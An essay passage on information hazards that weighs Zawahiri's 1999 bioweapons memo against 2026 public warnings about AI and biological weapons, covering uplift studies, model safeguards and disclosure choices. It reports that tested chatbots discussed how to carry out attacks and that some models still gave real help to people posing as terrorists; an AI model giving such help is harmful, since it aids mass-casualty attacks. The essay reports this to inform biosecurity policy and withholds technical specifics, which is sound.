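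More generally, if *N* groups are already trying and a warning adds *n* more, the defences must cut each group's chance by more than *n* ÷ (*N* + *n*). If the warning adds one group, the cut must be more than half when one group was already trying, and more than a tenth when nine were.

The required cut also depends on who the newcomers are. If each of the two new groups has a 1% chance because it is less competent, the required cut falls from a third to a fifth. If one of them would have started anyway, the warning adds only one group, and a cut of one sixth is enough. Both adjustments are relevant to al-Qaeda, which was bad at the work and had other reasons to attempt it. The warning's benefit includes only defences that governments would not have built without a public warning, and new attackers may start work long before those defences are ready.

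The illustration so far assumes that attackers' chances stay at 2% if everyone keeps quiet, but they may rise, because technology improves whether or not anyone discusses it. Suppose that without a warning, each of the original four groups' chances would rise to 3%. The expected number of attacks would then be 0.12. A warning that attracted two more groups would lead to the same expected number if the defences only held all six groups' chances at 2%.

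Crawford and colleagues make this objection to silence explicitly. They argue that careful people may avoid discussing a dangerous scenario while bad actors go on thinking about it, leaving nobody prepared when an attack comes. Politicians may also refuse to fund defences against a danger the public has never heard of. These examples are hypothetical too, but Lewis and colleagues describe a real case. In 2013 researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins apparently couldn't neutralise, and they withheld its genetic sequence for safety. This limited the number of groups that could work on a treatment and delayed the discovery that the threat was smaller than it looked. When other laboratories eventually tested the strain, they found that an existing antitoxin worked.

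It is less clear how often worries about information hazards silence useful discussion. In a comment on Crawford and colleagues' post, Lewis disagreed that these worries were the main obstacle to discussion. He thought people in biosecurity often kept quiet for other reasons, including political sensitivity and the risk of alienating officials whose support they needed.

Bakerlee and Alexanian suggest a middle course in some cases: telling only a few people who could develop countermeasures. Lewis and colleagues likewise favour disclosing information in whatever way most disadvantages bad actors. Selective disclosure works best for technical findings, where a few specialists can address the problem. It is less useful when an official wants a legislature to fund vaccines or laboratories, because the voters and politicians he has to persuade get their news from the same places as everyone else.

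## The precedent and public warnings about AI

In 2026 some scientists who test AI models for biological risks faced the choice that Den Beste had written about in 2001. They had found that chatbots would discuss how to carry out an attack, and they had to decide how much to tell a newspaper. The New York Times' *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026) reports that Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at MIT, and others worry that news articles about these risks could give bad actors a road map. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, asked the newspaper to leave out the name of a pathogen and other specifics for fear of inspiring an attack. Esvelt thought some of his transcripts were too dangerous to share.

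The scientists mostly withheld details, but the enemy in Zawahiri's memo gave him no details either. He says he learned that the weapons were simple to produce. The scientists let the newspaper publish a similar message, that chatbots can now help with such weapons, so they guarded against the hazard of revealing details but accepted the attention hazard.

The article doesn't mention Zawahiri, and the memo seems to have had little influence on writing about AI. Peter Bergen left it out of his long September 2026 article on terrorists, AI and weapons of mass destruction for CTC Sentinel (2026), the journal of the Combating Terrorism Center. His is the most surprising omission, since his own book on bin Laden reprinted the memo. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026), which summarises a meeting of more than 50 experts, has a passage on information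 hazards, but it concerns datasets and recipes that a model could learn from. *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, published by the online AI publication Transformer, doesn't use the episode either.

Some people in the field must know about the al-Qaeda episode. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) thanks Bakerlee, Alexanian and Lewis for their help, and all three have used the episode in their own work.

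### Warnings and the race to build AI

A related worry is that people in governments and companies who hear that AI could give its owner decisive power, and that it could also end in disaster, may absorb only the first point and conclude that their own side had better get there first. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, treat talk of a race as a risk in itself, separate from the risk of an actual race. One danger they identify is that competitors will cut corners. A collection of essays from the Bennett School (2026) at Cambridge also challenges the view of AI as a zero-sum competition.

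Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from AI, makes a similar point about biology in a paper printed with the Federation of American Scientists report. States could start an arms race if they believe that others are using AI to develop biological weapons, or even defences against them. This is closer to what Ishii is supposed to have concluded from the Geneva Protocol than to anything in Zawahiri's memo.

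The memo is a poor precedent for the race argument. Zawahiri says his side had overlooked biological weapons, whereas governments and large companies have been watching AI closely for years. A warning might make them move faster, but so do money, prestige and competition from each other's products, so the warning's effect would be even harder to isolate than it is with al-Qaeda.

### Bergen on hype and the new alarm

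Bergen begins with the costs of exaggerating the threat, which go well beyond giving terrorists ideas. After the September 11 attacks, senior Bush administration officials became preoccupied with terrorists using weapons of mass destruction. Vice President Cheney travelled with a full biohazard suit. The United States invaded Iraq partly for fear that Saddam Hussein would give al-Qaeda weapons that he turned out not to have. By Bergen's figures, the invasion and the civil war that followed killed about 200,000 Iraqi civilians. The war also helped produce al-Qaeda in Iraq, which set off a series of chlorine bombs in 2006 and 2007. Exaggerated fear of such attacks therefore helped cause some, even if no terrorist got the idea from a warning.

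The chlorine bombs killed people by their blast, and the CIA officer who ran operations against the bombers told Bergen that nobody was dying from the gas. Islamic State later had about 30,000 fighters and could tax a population larger than New York City's, but it made only weak mustard gas. Bergen contrasts Bruce Ivins, a leading government researcher on biological weapons, with the gunman who killed 49 people in an Orlando nightclub in 2016 without training from any terrorist group. The FBI held Ivins solely responsible for the 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people.

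Despite this history, Bergen does not dismiss the warnings about AI. He thinks terrorists failed mainly because the technical barriers were so high, and that AI and synthetic biology may lower them. He cites work announced in August 2026, in which Stanford scientists used AI to design and make 16 new viruses, none of them pathogens. He adds that such work is still highly complex and needs special laboratories.

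His evidence on how militants use AI is more modest. In July 2026 Antonia Juelich of Cambridge University published a study based on interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian militant group. They had used AI to plan attacks and design explosives, and Islamic State members had come to train them in person. None of this involved weapons of mass destruction, but it goes beyond propaganda, which DW describes as extremist groups' main use of AI over the past three or four years.

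Bergen also quotes Daniel Byman and V. S. Subrahmanian, who wrote that terrorists are "often capable adopters" of technology, though not pioneers in the usual sense. This fits Zawahiri, who relied on other people's old books and wanted to hire a specialist. Groups like his take up what others have developed, so what others say is possible matters to them. Bergen notes from another article in the same journal that they also tend to prefer accessible, reliable methods. A warning can't make a weapon reliable. Broekaert and Clarke add that analysts have often been wrong to assume that a new technology will transform terrorism.

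Bergen says the present alarm feels like reality and not "politicized hype" because it comes from the leaders of the AI industry instead of politicians. This reason is weak by itself, because executives gain when people believe their products are powerful, and the warnings of the 1990s came from experts as well as politicians. But a company that says its product might help a mass murderer invites regulation and lawsuits, so it would not say this lightly. When Cohen held up his bag of sugar, he also knew less about anthrax than executives know about their own models.

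### Similarities with 1999

Public warnings about AI carry much the same message as the one Zawahiri reported. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) says that AI lowers the barriers to bioterrorism and that a group like Aum could do far more damage with its help. In an essay that Transformer quotes, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, worries about malicious people of average ability getting "an easy way to kill millions of people". He perhaps speaks with even more authority than the officials of the 1990s, because his own company makes the technology he is describing.

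The warnings might also be exaggerated in the same way. Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin (2026), in *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats?*, use the term "false affordance" for something a tool only seems to let its user do. Al-Qaeda's belief that biological weapons were easy to produce was much the same kind of mistake, though about a type of weapon rather than a tool.

People have disagreed for years about whether AI's help is also partly illusory. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the early experiments and found that those comparing chatbots with ordinary internet access had shown no significant uplift. In a later trial by the non-profit Active Site, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks with either a chatbot or only the internet. Transformer reports that between 5% and 7% of each group completed the three core tasks. Many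 of the novices found YouTube the most helpful resource.

But that trial used a model from mid-2025, and the models of late 2026 are much more capable. Even in 2025, one model outscored 94% of expert virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. By that December, OpenAI was describing its latest model as "on the cusp" of helping novices cause severe biological harm. It would be reckless to assume that future terrorists will waste their time as al-Qaeda largely did.

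### Differences from 1999

People already know about AI without being warned about it. More than a billion people use it, and companies spend heavily to attract more. Senator Mark Warner told Fortune (2025) that it had been obvious since ChatGPT's release in late 2022 that malign actors would experiment with it, as the public did. House lawmakers had also heard that Islamic State and al-Qaeda were running workshops to teach their supporters to use AI. The specific concern about biology has been public since at least 2023, when Semafor published *Why AI-assisted bioterrorism became a top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic*, so one more general warning can add little.

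Someone can know that a tool exists without knowing its most harmful use, and Bostrom's point was that defenders who search for that use can give away what they find. But a chatbot can now do some of that search. The New York Times describes one that ranked threats to livestock by the damage they might cause, and Relman said another was answering questions he "hadn't thought to ask". An attacker who can get such advice from a chatbot depends less on what worried officials say in public.

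The second difference is that an AI model may supply uplift as well as the idea. Public alarm gave Zawahiri a reason to start but didn't help him carry out the work. For that he relied on Rauf, who couldn't get the strain. In 2025 police in Gujarat arrested a physician and accused him of plotting a toxin attack for Islamic State. The lead investigator told The New York Times that the man had sought advice from ChatGPT and AI-powered Google searches. OpenAI replied that, according to public reports, he had sought information that was already online. The material Zawahiri read was also publicly available, but he had no AI model to answer his questions about it.

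Righetti's model of the risk helps to show why this matters. It concerns individuals or very small groups who might start an epidemic, and it estimates separately how many people could make a suitable virus and what share of them would try. A warning that worked as Zawahiri described would raise the share who try, while uplift mainly raises the number who could succeed. In one scenario a future AI coaches people through both the laboratory work and the planning. The number of capable people rises from 89,000 to 981,000, and the yearly chance of an epidemic from 0.15% to 1.05%. (Righetti also assumes that, among people without a doctorate in laboratory biology, the share who try would double.)

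An attention hazard adds more risk as the tools improve. Suppose, for illustration, that a public warning doubled the number of attempts again. That would add 0.15 percentage points to the yearly risk without the AI coach and 1.05 points, seven times as much, with it.

A missing safeguard also raises the risk, however. If the warning led to safeguards that eliminated the effect of the AI coach, the yearly risk would be 0.3% even with twice as many attempts, far below 1.05%. If the safeguards removed only half of the increase, the risk would be 0.6% before the doubling and 1.2% after it, and the warning would have done more harm than good. Nobody has measured how many attempts a warning causes. Righetti's estimates are also very uncertain, with a 90% range of 0.15% to about 13% for the AI scenario.

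A third difference is that developers can add safeguards that restrict what their models answer. In 1999 no one could have withdrawn the books on Zawahiri's list. Google told The New York Times that its newest models would no longer answer the more serious questions that scientists had put to earlier ones. These restrictions are imperfect. Bergen cites tests from July 2026 in which some models still gave real help to people posing as terrorists. Developers also can't recall an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download, so a warning about such a model is closer to the situation in 1999.

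### The case for specific warnings

Esvelt worries about publicity but says that companies can't fix a problem unless an expert warns them of it. Experts can give some warnings privately. The company that hired Relman added safeguards after his tests, though he thought them insufficient. But he signed a confidentiality agreement and can't name the chatbot, so customers and legislators can't press the company to do more.

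Private warnings to officials have a similar weakness. In 2023 Esvelt helped prepare a demonstration of what a chatbot could do, and a colleague took it to a White House meeting. That October President Biden ordered federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders for dangerous sequences. It isn't clear that the demonstration influenced the order. President Trump rescinded it before the rule took effect, and the deadline for a replacement passed. According to Transformer, no one in the United States was required to screen orders in early 2026. By then several of the government's leading biosecurity experts had left without being replaced, so some of what officials had learned in private meetings was lost.

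A law lasts longer, but legislators have to argue for it in public. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill in early 2026 to make screening compulsory. In June, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Sam Altman of OpenAI warned publicly that some AI systems outperform virologists with doctorates on questions about laboratory procedures. Bergen's sources for this warning include a statement supporting mandatory screening. Supporting screening seems a sensible way to warn, because screening helps against many threats and its advocates don't have to say which one they fear most.

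Vague warnings also have drawbacks. *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, an online essay, argues that politicians never understood that a failed AI bill was about the risk of extinction, though some people concluded that a more watered-down version might have passed. It quotes Senator Ted Cruz saying that regulation would put the United States behind China in the race to lead AI. So a cautious message did not prevent the reaction that critics of race rhetoric fear, and it may also have failed to convey the danger.

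Warnings get governments to act, and can do so even when they are inaccurate. Peppin and colleagues wrote that news stories about AI and biological risk, often featuring chief executives, had led to policy, though they thought the evidence at the time didn't support the popular concerns. Outsiders can't easily judge such warnings because, as the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes, key evidence about malicious actors and the biological abilities of models is confidential to prevent misuse. Participants at the Federation of American Scientists meeting suggested publishing general findings and sharing the sensitive details through protected channels, which would at least give the public something to check a warning against.

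### The Mythos announcement

Anthropic took a similar approach to AI hacking in 2026. The case is included for comparison and neither uses the memo nor concerns biological weapons.

In April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said that it was restricting access because of a leap in the model's hacking ability. It gave the model to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. Attackers could learn from this prominent warning roughly what AI could now do, but the restriction kept the model from them. People still remembered the warning in September, when Semafor's *Experts warn of threats of AI bioterrorism* (2026) quoted a safety expert who feared "a 'Mythos' moment" for AI and biology.

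Defenders had only a short head start. On 9 June, about two months after the announcement, Anthropic released a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.
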